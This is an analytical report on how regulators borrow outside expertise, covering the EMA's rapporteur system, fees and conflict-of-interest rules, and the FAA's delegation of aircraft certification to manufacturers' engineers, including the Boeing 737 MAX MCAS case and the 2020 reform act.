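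By day 210 the committee adopts an opinion, usually by consensus. If members cannot agree, the majority decides, and the EMA publishes the dissenters' names and arguments. This gives a dissenting member a public outlet that Carmen Segarra did not have at the New York Fed. A company that dislikes the opinion can ask for a re-examination within 15 days. The committee then appoints a different rapporteur and co-rapporteur, who may not consider new evidence.

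The EMA only makes recommendations. The European Commission takes the legally binding decision, usually within 67 days, according to Pink Sheet's *EU CHMP Opinions And MAA Updates*.

The 210 days exclude the time when the clock is stopped, which averaged 159 days in 2025. A company whose review used all 210 days would wait about a year for an opinion and 14 months for a licence.

### What a second team adds

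A second team can catch a simple mistake, such as a misread table. Suppose each team has a one-in-five chance of missing a flaw. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss it one time in 25. The real chance must be higher, because both teams read the same application, follow the same EMA guidelines and may share the same assumptions about the disease.

Comparing the two reports also shows the committee where a conclusion depends on judgement. If the Swedish team thinks that dropouts undermine the main trial and the Portuguese team hardly mentions them, the committee knows to ask the company about them. Using two teams offers some protection against capture, because an assessor who hoped to work for the company one day would have to get a lenient report past a team in another country with a different employer.

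But a second team cannot examine data that the application leaves out. EMA assessors have traditionally relied on the company's own analyses, while FDA statisticians can redo them using each patient's data. One statistician with that data may therefore notice problems that two teams would miss without it. The EMA has been running a pilot in which its assessors also examine raw trial data.

The main burden is on assessors' time. The EMA reports that the rapporteur's team spent an average of 277 hours on each application to use an existing medicine for a new purpose. The co-rapporteur's team spent an average of 135 hours, which increased the total work by about half. These averages cover only ten applications for rapporteurs and three for co-rapporteurs, and the EMA warns that its sample is not fully representative.

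The EMA is testing whether it can sometimes do without the second team. In March 2025 it started a two-year pilot with a single CHMP rapporteur for simpler biosimilars, which are near-copies of biological medicines already on sale. According to EMA's *Key achievements in 2025*, the aim is to make the best use of scarce expertise without lowering quality. Biosimilars seem a sensible place to try this because doctors have already used the original medicine for years. Dropping the second team would be much riskier for a new gene therapy.

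### Who does the work, and who gets paid

Companies pay for most of this through fees, which supplied 91% of the EMA's income in 2025. The EU budget supplied 8%. For a medicine with a new active substance, companies paid an average of about €723,000 per application after reductions, far less than the $4.3 million the FDA charges.

A regulation that has applied since January 1, 2025 bases fees on the estimated cost of the work and sets the same payment for every national agency doing the same task. The EMA's budget rose by 22% to €600 million, mainly because national agencies now receive a larger share of the fees.

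The EMA breaks down the €234.7 million due to national agencies for their work in 2025 by country.

| Country | All work | Assessing new human medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | €30.9 million | €6.4 million |
| Netherlands | €26.4 million | €4.5 million |
| Sweden | €22.3 million | €4.4 million |
| France | €18.0 million | €4.0 million |
| Denmark | €14.5 million | €2.1 million |
| Austria | €14.3 million | €3.5 million |
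| 23 other countries | €108.3 million | €20.0 million |

Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden together earned 34% of the total. For new human medicines, those three plus France and Austria earned 51%. Bulgaria earned only €61,000 for all its work, and Cyprus €3,500. Population explains only part of these differences, since Sweden has less than a fifth of Italy's population but earned more than twice as much.

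Assessment work is concentrated in some national agencies partly because the best team is chosen for each medicine. An agency that has assessed 20 lung cancer drugs is probably the best choice for the next one, which adds to its lead. This helps each review, but a hiring freeze in Germany or Sweden could slow approvals for the whole EU. Smaller and newer members still get some of the work. Poland earned more than Denmark for assessing new human medicines, and Croatia earned about the same.

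The flat payment may spread the work further, because the same sum pays for more of an assessor's time in Bulgaria than in Sweden. It won't help an agency that has no suitable assessors. Such an agency can start by joining a multinational team, in which a rapporteur brings in experts from other countries. For example, an Estonian toxicologist could work on a review led by Portugal even if Estonia had nobody to judge the drug's manufacture. She would gain experience while supplying a skill that the Portuguese team lacked.

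Paying national agencies also gives them a reason to compete for work. About €85 million of their 2025 income, or roughly €50,000 per medicine, came from the annual fees that companies pay for medicines already on the market. An agency can earn its share only if the Commission approves the medicine. The FDA's fee formula mostly avoids this kind of incentive.

The incentive to please companies is probably weak, because the money does not go to the assessors themselves and most of the committee comes from other countries. Companies also can't pick the most lenient agency, since the committee chooses the rapporteurs. In a separate EU procedure for medicines that don't go through the EMA, companies can choose which country leads the review, so the incentive is stronger.

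### The Brexit test

Britain's departure from the EU tested whether the network could cope with losing a leading member. The UK agency, the MHRA, oversaw almost a quarter of all human medicines ever approved through the EMA, according to Pink Sheet's *Massive Reallocation of UK Rapporteurships Likely As EMA Plans For Future* (2017). The MHRA and Britain's regulator of animal medicines were together rapporteur or co-rapporteur for more than 370 products, which now had to be reassigned.

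The EMA first surveyed the other national agencies to find out how much more work they could take. The EMA's *Redistribution of UK's portfolio of centrally authorised products* describes how it then matched medicines to agencies. Where possible, a medicine went to its existing co-rapporteur or to the peer reviewer from its original assessment. Other medicines went to agencies with experience of similar ones. One rapporteur took all of a company's medicines with the same active ingredient, to avoid duplicating work. The EMA gave generics, which are usually easier to oversee, to agencies that had done little EMA work but wanted more.

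Before the new teams took over, each new rapporteur was to "shadow" the British one, with a package of information from the EMA (Dias and Humphreys, 2018, *Operational preparedness for Brexit and re-allocation of UK product portfolio*). The EMA set the handover for March 30, 2019, when Britain was due to leave the EU, but Britain left ten months later.

The system of two teams made the handover much easier, because an agency outside Britain often knew the medicine already. But documents could not pass on everything the British assessors had learned from years of reviews, and the EU could no longer use those assessors as rapporteurs. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *MHRA will lose EMA work before Brexit transition period* reported that the MHRA would lose its role on the day Britain left, even though the country planned to stay closely tied to the EU until the end of 2020. An overseer that borrows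 expertise from other governments can lose it for reasons unrelated to the assessors' skills or work.

The remaining agencies filled the gap, at least in numbers. EMA's *Update on Rapporteur appointments* counts 190 to 210 rapporteurships for new applications each year from 2021 to 2023. Whether the quality of reviews suffered is less clear. The average clock stop peaked at 205 days in 2022, but its length depends heavily on how long companies take to answer, and the pandemic had also disrupted agencies' work. The network had almost two years to prepare, so its success does not show that it could cope with a sudden loss.

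Brexit also forced the EMA to move from London to Amsterdam. It leases its old offices until 2039 and has sublet them. If the tenant stopped paying, the EMA could owe up to €328 million.

### Too few assessors

In June 2026 the chair of the EMA's board, Rui Santos Ivo, described "shared pressures on resources, expertise and capacity" across the network, according to PharmTech (2026). Companies make the problem worse when they apply late. National agencies reserve assessors for the date a company has given, and those assessors may be busy with another medicine by the time the application arrives. According to the EMA, 8.2% of rapporteurships for new applications were reassigned in the first eight months of 2024, up from 4.2% in 2023.

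In October 2025 the EMA's board agreed that national agencies could use outside experts, including people from outside the EU, for more kinds of work. In principle, this could bring back some British assessors. The national agencies decide whether to use these experts and what to pay them, and the EMA will review the results within two years. The EU's AI Office can similarly consult a scientific panel.

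The EMA has also told assessors to concentrate on key questions and drop the "nice-to-haves". This saves time for companies as well as assessors. But an assessor may not know which questions matter until she has seen the answers.

### Conflicts of interest

A specialist who has run trials for a drug company may know more about a disease than anyone at a national agency, but may also want the company to succeed. The EMA requires its experts to declare their interests every year, and publishes the declarations with their CVs. Its staff check each expert's interests against the medicine or task before they take part.

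The EMA tightened its conflict-of-interest rules from May 2025, after rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. One of them, in 2024, annulled the refusal to approve Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence, in part because an expert whom the EMA had consulted had been the lead investigator for a rival product. Someone with a current interest in a product must now stay out of reviews of that product and of others for the same condition. People who have worked for a drug company, advised one or run its trials face a three-year cooling-off period. The EMA can still draw on some of an excluded specialist's knowledge by asking them specific questions as an expert witness.

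An expert who plans to take a job with a drug company must stop all EMA work as soon as she tells the agency about the plan. Two experts did so in 2025. The rule is stricter than those for many British regulators, but it cannot affect what an expert did while she was only hoping for a job.

The rules also depend on experts telling the truth. In 2025 the EMA checked the declarations of 934 new experts and found errors in 46 (4.9%). Fifteen of these experts had left out recent work for a drug or device company that appeared on their own CVs. Comparing a declaration with a CV won't reveal anything missing from both. The EMA also investigated two experts who had not declared interests incompatible with their work. One had a financial interest and the other was consulting for a drug company at the time. The EMA decided neither omission was deliberate or grossly negligent. One expert gave up the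 interest, and the other stopped working for the EMA while hers continued.

In 2012 the European Court of Auditors examined four EU agencies and concluded that none managed conflicts of interest adequately, although it considered the EMA's policies among the most advanced. The Court's recent annual audits mostly concern money. For 2024 it confirmed that the EMA's accounts were reliable, but criticized payments under some IT contracts and drew attention to the uncertainty over the London lease.

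Companies can pay the EMA for advice on how to design their trials, and national assessors provide much of it. National agencies earned €31.5 million from this advice on human medicines in 2025, and €44.9 million from assessing new ones. In 2019 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, asked the EMA to ensure, as far as possible, that the people who advise a company about a medicine are not the ones who later evaluate it. FDA reviewers face the same difficulty when they judge trials they helped to design. The EMA has more agencies to choose from, but separating the two jobs is hard if only a few assessors understand the disease.

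### The 2026 reform

The European Parliament gave final approval to a reform of EU medicines law on November 25, 2026. The reform consists of Regulation (EU) 2026/2648 and Directive (EU) 2026/2649. It enters into force on December 23, 2026, but most of it will not apply until December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a network for research on children's medicines. The 210-day procedure therefore remains in use for now.

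Under the reform, the EMA will have 180 days instead of 210 to assess a new medicine. The Commission's original proposal also cut the time for its own decision from 67 days to 46, according to EMA's *New regulations for the centralised procedure* (2024).

The reform also cuts the EMA's main scientific committees for human medicines from five to two. It will keep the CHMP and the drug-safety committee and abolish those for advanced therapies, rare diseases and children's medicines. This should free some experts from meetings and spare companies from dealing with several committees about one product. The EMA plans to support the remaining two committees with specialists and to give patients and health professionals more seats.

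It is less clear that national agencies can meet the shorter deadline. They will have 30 fewer days for each assessment, with much the same pool of people. If they cannot recruit more assessors, they will have to ask fewer questions, use single rapporteurs more often or rely more on outside experts.

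## How does the FAA delegate technical review to manufacturers' engineers?

The FAA gets most of its help from the companies it oversees, whereas the EMA borrows its assessors from other governments. When Boeing designs an airliner, senior engineers on Boeing's payroll approve many of the tests and calculations on the FAA's behalf. By 2004 the FAA had about 13,600 designees (people authorized to act for it), who did the "vast majority" of its certification work, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2004). The 13,600 included doctors who examine pilots as well as engineers who judge designs.

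### The warnings of 1980 and 1993

After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, killing 273 people, the government asked a committee of the National Academy of Sciences to examine how the FAA certified aircraft. *Type Certification and Rule Making*, a chapter of the committee's 1980 report, puts the FAA's team for a new airliner at 20 to 30 professionals, most of whom also had other duties. Boeing expected to have about 4,000 engineers working on its new 767 at the peak of design.

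Lockheed estimated that it would submit about 300,000 drawings and changes and about 2,000 engineering reports to certify a wide-body aircraft. To review the drawings and changes alone, thirty people doing nothing else for five years would each have to get through eight every working day.

The committee worried that senior FAA staff could not challenge the basic ideas behind a design, though it did not expect the FAA to match the companies' knowledge of every part. These staff gave most of the reports only a cursory review and tended to check details when they should have been questioning the overall concept. The committee still thought aircraft designs were satisfactory, largely because of the companies and their designees, and called the designee system "indispensable".

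GAO's transport director, Kenneth Mead (1993), told Congress in *Aircraft Certification* that the FAA had delegated 95% of the certification work on the Boeing 747-400, which it approved in 1989. FAA staff estimated that the share had been 70% to 75% in the early 1980s. Between 1980 and 1992, the number of designees working on new airliners rose from 299 to 1,287, while the number of FAA engineers and test pilots rose from 89 to 117.

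The 95% figure counts all activities equally, so it is not alarming in itself. The FAA could delegate thousands of routine checks and keep the few that matter most. In 1980 the agency still reserved for its own staff every test proposal and every analysis of what would happen if a part failed. But by 1993, according to GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (1993), FAA staff no longer approved test plans or such failure analyses.

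The FAA had also begun to delegate work because its staff did not understand it. On the 747-400, it let Boeing's designees approve the whole flight management system, which runs navigation and monitors other systems. For the same reason, it delegated key analyses of ten other systems, including the brakes. Only one of the 12 FAA engineers in Seattle and Los Angeles who approved aircraft software had taken a software course in the previous three fiscal years.

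### From the rules to the certificate

Under the FAA's procedure, the company must show that its aircraft meets the rules ("showing compliance"), and the FAA or a designee then determines that it does ("finding compliance"). FAA's *Type Certification* (2023) sets out the steps. For example, suppose a company has designed a new metal wing.

The FAA first sets the certification basis, the list of rules the aircraft must meet. These are normally the rules in force when the company applied. One of them requires the wing to last at least three seconds without breaking under one and a half times the greatest load expected in service.

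The FAA keeps some decisions for its own staff. If a design has a new feature that the rules don't cover, they write special conditions for it. They did this in the 1980s for small aircraft built from composite materials, until the FAA added standards for them to the rules in 1993. FAA staff also decide whether to grant exemptions, and whether a design that doesn't meet the letter of a rule is just as safe in some other way.

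The company then proposes a means of compliance for each rule, such as a ground test, a flight test, a calculation or a comparison with an earlier design. For the wing, it might calculate the loads and stresses, then bend a real wing to check the results. FAA staff must review unusual methods themselves, but they can leave well-established ones to a designee.

All this goes into a certification plan, which also names the designees the company wants to use and what each would approve. The FAA must agree to the plan before it approves tests or sends anyone to watch them. Its staff decide which findings to make themselves and which to delegate, but they must be directly involved in any decision critical to safety. They can leave a delegated finding entirely to the designee or reserve the right to review it. They tell the company which findings they have kept, but not which delegated findings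 they plan to review.

The next step is testing and analysis. The company builds a test wing and checks all of it against the drawings. An FAA inspector or a designee then checks the most important features, such as the thickness of the main spar, because engineers would learn little about the production wings from testing one with an unusually thick spar. An FAA engineer or a designee can approve the test plan, watch jacks bend the wing, and review the results.

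Finally, the designee either approves the company's report, which completes the finding, or recommends that the FAA approve it. The FAA itself issues the type certificate for a new airliner once the company has met every rule on the list.

### Individual designees and company units

For decades the FAA delegated technical review mainly to individual engineers at the manufacturers. An engineer's company usually nominated them, and the FAA appointed them after checking their experience and character. These engineers typically had 15 to 20 years' experience and held important technical jobs at the company. An FAA engineer supervised the work they did for the agency.

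In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets a qualified company set up a unit to make findings on the FAA's behalf. The FAA approves the unit's procedures and audits its work. Under the original rules, the company chose and managed the unit's members. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, Congress restored the FAA's say in appointments. The company must protect members from interference.

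The difference matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose the test wing breaks at 1.46 times the greatest expected load instead of 1.5. The company strengthens the weak spot and wants to show by calculation that the new version is strong enough, because building and breaking another wing would take months. Someone has to decide whether a calculation is good enough to replace a second test.

An individual designee who doubted a calculation could take the problem to the FAA engineer who supervised her. He would know her work and could decide to make the finding himself. In an ODA, her supervisor would be another company employee, and the unit could approve the calculation and keep the records for a later audit. The FAA could still step in, but it would have to learn of the dispute first, and its staff might never have met her.

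The ODA has advantages, because the FAA can oversee one organization instead of hundreds of individuals and can hold the company responsible for the whole unit. But according to *Regulatory Capture at the FAA*, GAO warned in 2006 that the change would remove the FAA from direct oversight of the people doing the work, and so thought it important to use designees only for less critical work. A former chairman of the US accident investigation board, writing in Skift (2013), saw a slide towards self-certification and complained that the committee that helped develop the process was made up of industry members.

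FAA staff had similar worries about a later reorganization. The *Aircraft Certification "Transformation" Pre-Decisional Involvement Report* (2017), a dissent by the staff unions PASS, NATCA and AFSCME, describes a plan to cut the share of certification resources spent on direct involvement from about 40% to 15%. The unions had an interest in protecting their members' jobs, but those members would also have to assess aircraft with less direct involvement.

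### Europe's design organisation approvals

The European Union also relies on manufacturers' engineers, but they do not act on the regulator's behalf. A company that wants to certify an airliner must first get a design organisation approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), by showing that it has suitable staff and a sound system for checking its own designs. Engineers who did not produce a piece of evidence must check and sign it on the company's behalf.

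EASA then decides which evidence to examine itself, based on how new and complex a feature is, how serious a mistake would be, and how well the company has performed before. EASA issues the type certificate, but approved companies can approve minor design changes on their own.

| | Individual US designee | ODA under the 2005 rules | European design approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the engineer? | The company nominates, the FAA appoints | The company | The company |
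| Whom does she act for? | The FAA | The FAA, through the company's unit | The company |
| Who supervises her checks? | An FAA engineer | The company's unit | The company |
| What does the overseer mainly check? | Her qualifications and work | The unit's procedures and a sample of its work | The company's system and selected evidence |

In the broken-wing case, a company engineer would check the new calculation and EASA would decide whether to check it too. Responsibility is clearer because nobody has to serve both the company and the regulator. But the engineer has less protection, since she has no official role to invoke if her managers want her to sign. In practice, an ODA may be closer to the European system than to the older American one, despite its members' legal status.

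### The case for delegation

Replacing the designees would be very hard. To match their numbers in 1992, the FAA would have needed 11 times as many engineers and test pilots for new airliners as it had. It could have replaced them with fewer people than that, because designees also do ordinary work for their companies. But it would have had to recruit mostly from the same companies, and its new staff would gradually have lost touch with current designs, whereas delegation gives the FAA access to people who still work on them.

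The 1980 committee took the conflict of interest seriously but thought several safeguards limited it. Engineers cared about their professional reputations, and designees mostly did reviews that the company would have wanted anyway. The FAA also supervised them and kept the most critical decisions for itself. The last two safeguards had weakened by 1993, and the ODA further weakened supervision of individual engineers.

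Manufacturers also have strong reasons to avoid crashes. After a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled options to buy McDonnell Douglas's DC-10, and few bought its successor. The company eventually merged with Boeing. But a late aircraft can ruin a company too, and a manager under pressure to meet a deadline may care more about an immediate delay than about a crash that will probably never happen.

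The safety record is the best argument for delegation. Mead reported that 173 airliners were damaged beyond economic repair in accidents between 1983 and 1992. Of the 122 accidents whose cause investigators had identified, 16 (13%) were due to a failure of the aircraft's design, systems or structure, and 84 (69%) were due to crew errors. Confusing designs may have contributed to some of those crew errors. Still, a system that regularly approved dangerous aircraft should have produced far more design failures.

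Aviation's safety record does not show how much the FAA contributed to it. GAO gave most of the credit to the manufacturers, and Woodlock, a sociologist of law, notes that some scholars see no direct link between regulation and the safety record. In 1991 a Boeing 767, the model on which Boeing had planned to use 4,000 engineers, crashed in Thailand after a thrust reverser deployed in flight, killing 223 people. Thrust reversers help slow an aircraft on landing. Investigators concluded that nobody had used flight or wind tunnel tests to verify what would happen if one deployed at high speed. The US investigator told GAO that he thought the FAA had added little value in this case.

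### Judging the people instead of the aircraft

The sociologist John Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, argues that more money and staff would not close the FAA's expertise gap, because certifying an aircraft takes judgement that people acquire by designing aircraft. An outside overseer will always lack some of that judgement. The FAA therefore assesses which engineers it can trust and relies on them to judge the aircraft.

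One of his examples is the test in which engineers fire dead birds into a running engine. The FAA chose a speed of 200 knots. A pilots' association objected that the test should use 250 knots, because airliners may fly that fast at low altitude. The FAA replied that a faster bird could do less damage, because the fan blades would slice it differently. Which speed does more damage depends on the shape of the blades and how they break, and the association doubted that anyone had proved the FAA's claim. A written rule cannot settle such questions, and an engine needs many tests like this one.

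According to Downer, FAA staff have interactional expertise, so they can talk to designers well enough to learn which engineers are respected by their colleagues. If several good engineers have doubts about a system, the FAA will probably hear about it. Downer found similar habits elsewhere. For example, an oil industry regulator asked contractors to consult him before replacing key people.

Some official documents fit this account. Under the FAA's current procedure, staff are supposed to consider their confidence in the company and its designees when deciding how closely to get involved. In 1998 a National Research Council committee advised the FAA to have its engineers focus on the quality of companies' design teams and processes instead of looking for problems in specific designs. Downer also cites a review of 90 certification engineers, 43% of whom had received little or no technical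 training that directly supported certification. Many had studied management instead. The FAA may have come to see its job as judging people, but it could equally have just neglected training.

Downer's evidence, which comes mainly from official reports and conversations with engineers and regulators, shows that officials rely on trust. It doesn't show how often they trust the right people, and even an honest, widely respected engineer can be wrong about a new system.

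The 1980 committee found that the gap in expertise between the FAA and the companies was smaller in flight testing than in design. It also thought that a good team of specialists could judge a wing from a small sample of the data by asking about the loads, the structure that carries them, the ways it could fail and the tests that confirm the analysis. If the committee was right, hiring and training better engineers could have closed more of the gap than Downer suggests.

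Relying on respected engineers also does little to expose assumptions they all share. Downer notes that the industry and the FAA mostly define a safe aircraft as one that doesn't crash. Critics say this definition makes it hard to argue for smoke hoods or backward-facing seats, which could help people survive a crash.

The ODA also makes this kind of oversight harder, because the company chooses and supervises the engineers. If the FAA's skill lies in knowing which engineers to trust, it loses much of that skill under this arrangement. It can still assess the company as a whole, as the 1998 committee recommended, but a company with a good reputation may have one weak team.

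In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), Downer adds a reason not to expect the same results in other industries. FAA guidance says that a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. No test programme could confirm such a figure. Lockheed, for example, planned about 1,600 hours of flight tests for a new aircraft. Downer argues that the predictions cannot work in principle but turn out well in practice because manufacturers change their designs cautiously and learn from a huge number of flights. Nuclear engineers have far fewer reactors to learn from. Delegation may therefore look safer in aviation than it would in an industry without that experience.

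### The FAA's senior specialists

In 1979 the FAA began recruiting a small group of leading experts, called National Resource Specialists, to help its ordinary certification engineers with subjects such as composite materials and advanced electronics. The 1980 committee proposed a larger, central engineering organization that would start with 20 to 30 specialists and eventually include at least half of the FAA's aerospace engineers and test pilots. Its members would question companies about basic design choices at a few key points in each project.

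The FAA identified a need for 23 specialists but authorized only 11 posts, and it had filled eight by 1993, according to GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (1993). The FAA said it could not attract qualified people. Its staff were still under ordinary civil service pay rules at the time. According to the report's web page, a new assessment in 1995 put the need at 18, and the FAA had hired two more specialists by July 1996.

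Even a few specialists could make a difference if someone consulted them in time. One specialist learned from an industry contact that Boeing's proposed design for the 777 left out "crack stoppers", which keep cracks in the aircraft's skin from growing dangerously long. He intervened, and Boeing began to review its testing. The FAA engineer on the project had not asked him for help because she did not think there was a problem.

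In May 1996 the FAA issued guidance on when to involve the specialists, now called Chief Scientific and Technical Advisors, including at early meetings. Under the 2023 procedure, the managers in charge of a certification project decide whether to invite one to join or advise the team.

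## What did the Boeing 737 MAX show about delegation?

In March 2017 the FAA approved the 737 MAX, an update of an airliner first certified in 1967. The agency had delegated most of the certification work to Boeing's ODA, a unit whose members Boeing chose and managed. A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Before both crashes, software that few people at the FAA understood repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

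### How MCAS worked

The MAX's larger engines saved fuel but tended to push its nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. The control column would then feel too light to satisfy the FAA's rules. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing on the tail, to bring the nose back down.

Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed, which airline pilots almost never make, and let it move the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated (Kitroeff, Gelles and Nicas, 2019, *The Roots of Boeing's 737 Max Crisis*, The New York Times). The new version relied on a single sensor. If that sensor wrongly showed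 a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down during an ordinary climb, and could do it again after the pilot corrected it.

Boeing counted on pilots to step in if MCAS malfunctioned. FAA guidance for test flights often allowed one second to recognize a malfunction and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. A pilot who took ten seconds would face the full 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team convened by the FAA, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that it had found no studies to support the guidance. A NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer delays, even when the pilots expected something to go wrong.

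The team also questioned how Boeing calculated the risk of an MCAS failure. Boeing classed one kind of failure as "hazardous", a step below catastrophic, so its probability could be no more than one in 10 million. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the chance of the failure by a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the part of its flight range where the failure was hazardous. This allowed the system itself to have a failure probability of one in 10,000. The team said this was not a standard way to show that a system was safe. The method also assumed that the failure was dangerous only in unusual flying conditions, but both crashes happened within minutes of takeoff.

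### What the FAA knew

At first the FAA kept the job of reviewing the MCAS safety documents for its own staff. Boeing's early review described an early, milder version of MCAS and did not treat it as risky, so the FAA's engineers saw little reason to look closely. In 2016 FAA managers let Boeing approve a batch of safety assessments they considered low risk, including the one for MCAS. Boeing was strengthening MCAS at the time but never sent the FAA an updated assessment. According to Kitroeff and her colleagues, the rules did not require one.

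One FAA test pilot learned the details of the MCAS expansion in briefings that year, but his job was to judge how the aircraft flew, not whether the system was safe. Boeing's briefings to other FAA staff mentioned the expansion but played down its importance, according to Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. The FAA also let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed did not fully know what the system did.

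Boeing's paperwork made MCAS harder to understand as a whole. Because the MAX was legally a change to an existing aircraft, many of the documents revised older ones, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them.

After the Lion Air crash, FAA engineers searched their files and found little about MCAS. The agency reminded pilots of an existing emergency procedure and let the MAX keep flying. In January 2019 its engineers questioned Boeing in detail, then concluded in a draft report that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from Boeing's safety assessment. FAA managers were still reviewing the draft when a second MAX crashed.

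### The inquiries

Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the US accident investigation board, led the Joint Authorities Technical Review. His 28 colleagues came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, and the FAA members had not worked on certifying the MAX. The team spent two weeks examining Boeing's certification records and questioned Boeing and FAA staff. They concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. They believed the FAA would probably have made Boeing change the design if it had been more involved. However, they could not see what Boeing had told FAA staff in briefings.

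The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed faulty engineering assumptions, production pressure and concealment at Boeing, along with weak oversight by the FAA. Investigators spent 18 months interviewing at least two dozen Boeing and FAA employees and reviewing about 600,000 pages of records, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, but much of the evidence came from Boeing's own documents.

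The Department of Transportation's inspector general compiled a factual history of the certification, then assessed the FAA's procedures in 2021. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. This is more worrying than if someone had broken the rules, because another dangerous system could have passed the same process. The FAA relied on the manufacturer to identify important changes, and Boeing had not identified MCAS as one.

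### Why the FAA missed the danger

The FAA's Boeing office was short of expertise. It had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to oversee a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people. Two engineers responsible for flight controls, with 50 years' experience between them, left while Boeing was developing the MAX. According to Kitroeff and colleagues, they saw the work as mostly paper pushing. One of their replacements had little experience of flight controls, and the other had finished a master's degree three years earlier. Delegation was meant to make up for a shortage of specialists, but it seems to have made the job less attractive to the specialists the FAA had.

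Still, the FAA says its staff spent 110,000 hours certifying the MAX. Better engineers might have asked what would happen if the sensor failed, but they would also have needed to know that MCAS had changed.

The evidence that Boeing withheld information is stronger. According to the House report, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a 2012 simulator test, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. In a January 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS, though a jury acquitted one of them the next year. Boeing maintained that it had followed the FAA's procedures, and the briefings show that it did not hide the expansion from everyone.

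There is also good evidence that Boeing's managers pressured designees. HeraldNet's *Boeing pressured FAA-authorized engineers on safety issues* (2019) reports that in 2016 a senior designee resisted managers who wanted less demanding tests of the fire-suppression system around the MAX's engines, and that Boeing removed him from the program. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a whistleblower gave to the House committee, 39% of the designees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. The inspector general documented managers pushing for approvals without leaving enough time for review.

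The FAA said in 2019 that it had received no reports of pressure to speed up the MAX's certification. This is only mildly reassuring, because Boeing's procedures made such reports difficult. A designee with a problem first had to try to solve it inside the unit. She could contact the FAA directly only about technical questions, and had to give the unit a summary of the conversation afterward. None of the inquiries established that pressure changed the finding on MCAS, but pressure may help explain why several designees kept safety concerns inside the company.

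FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists too. In the clearest case, FAA engineers worried that debris from a broken engine could cut the cables that control the MAX's rudder, and suggested a second set of cables or a computerized control. In July 2015 the agency's Seattle chief sided with Boeing, which did not want to redesign the aircraft. Managers conceded in writing that the design did not meet FAA guidelines, but considered a change impractical so late in the program. An internal panel later found that managers' support for Boeing had created mistrust.

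The cables had nothing to do with the crashes, and there is no sign that FAA engineers objected to MCAS and were overruled. But *How FAA delegated a pivotal 737 safety analysis to Boeing* (Gates, 2019) reports that managers pushed engineers to delegate safety assessments and approve them quickly. The FAA told The New York Times that the decision to delegate the MCAS review reflected its team's consensus.

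The most convincing explanation for MCAS is that Boeing did not properly tell the FAA about a dangerous change, and that the FAA had given up the review most likely to reveal it. The shortage of expertise made both mistakes harder for the FAA to notice. More specialists would have helped, but the cables show that they also needed managers who would back them.

### Where the 96% figure comes from

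Kitroeff and her colleagues reported in a 2019 investigation that by 2018 the FAA was letting Boeing certify 96% of its own work. They attributed the figure to one unnamed FAA official and did not explain whether it counted documents, decisions or hours. People often cite it as the share of the MAX that Boeing certified, but it is for the year after the FAA approved the first MAX and does not refer to that aircraft in particular.

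By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the MAX's certification, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' article on the inspector general's audit, *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

| Share delegated | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Certification work on the Boeing 747-400, approved in 1989 | GAO |
| About 40% | MAX certification plans whose acceptance the FAA delegated at the start | Joint Authorities Technical Review |
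| 87% | MAX certification delegated by 2016 | Inspector general, reported by Fierce Electronics |
| 96% | Boeing's certification of its own work in 2018 | FAA official quoted by Kitroeff and colleagues |

The percentages measure different things, so they don't show a steady trend. For MCAS, the total share of work delegated mattered less than the FAA's decision to delegate responsibility for safety documents it had first kept for itself.

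### The 2020 reform act

Weeks before the Lion Air crash, Congress told the FAA to streamline certification further. In December 2020, Congress changed direction and passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act.

The act still lets the FAA delegate findings about airliner features whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, as well as reviews of their safety assessments. Unless the task is routine, the FAA must first check the assumptions about how people will behave. For MCAS, this would have meant checking whether pilots could respond in four seconds. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots, including how it might fail.

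These two rules depend on each other. The manufacturer is still the first to analyze how dangerous a failure would be, and if it underestimates the danger, the FAA may treat the feature as routine. Disclosure gives the FAA a chance to catch the mistake if the agency has someone who can recognize it.

The FAA must now approve new members of a company's certification unit, but the company still employs them and decides their pay and promotion. Supervisors who interfere with a member's work for the FAA can be fined, and members may speak to FAA staff directly. These protections would have helped a member who doubted MCAS, but not one who shared Boeing's assumptions.

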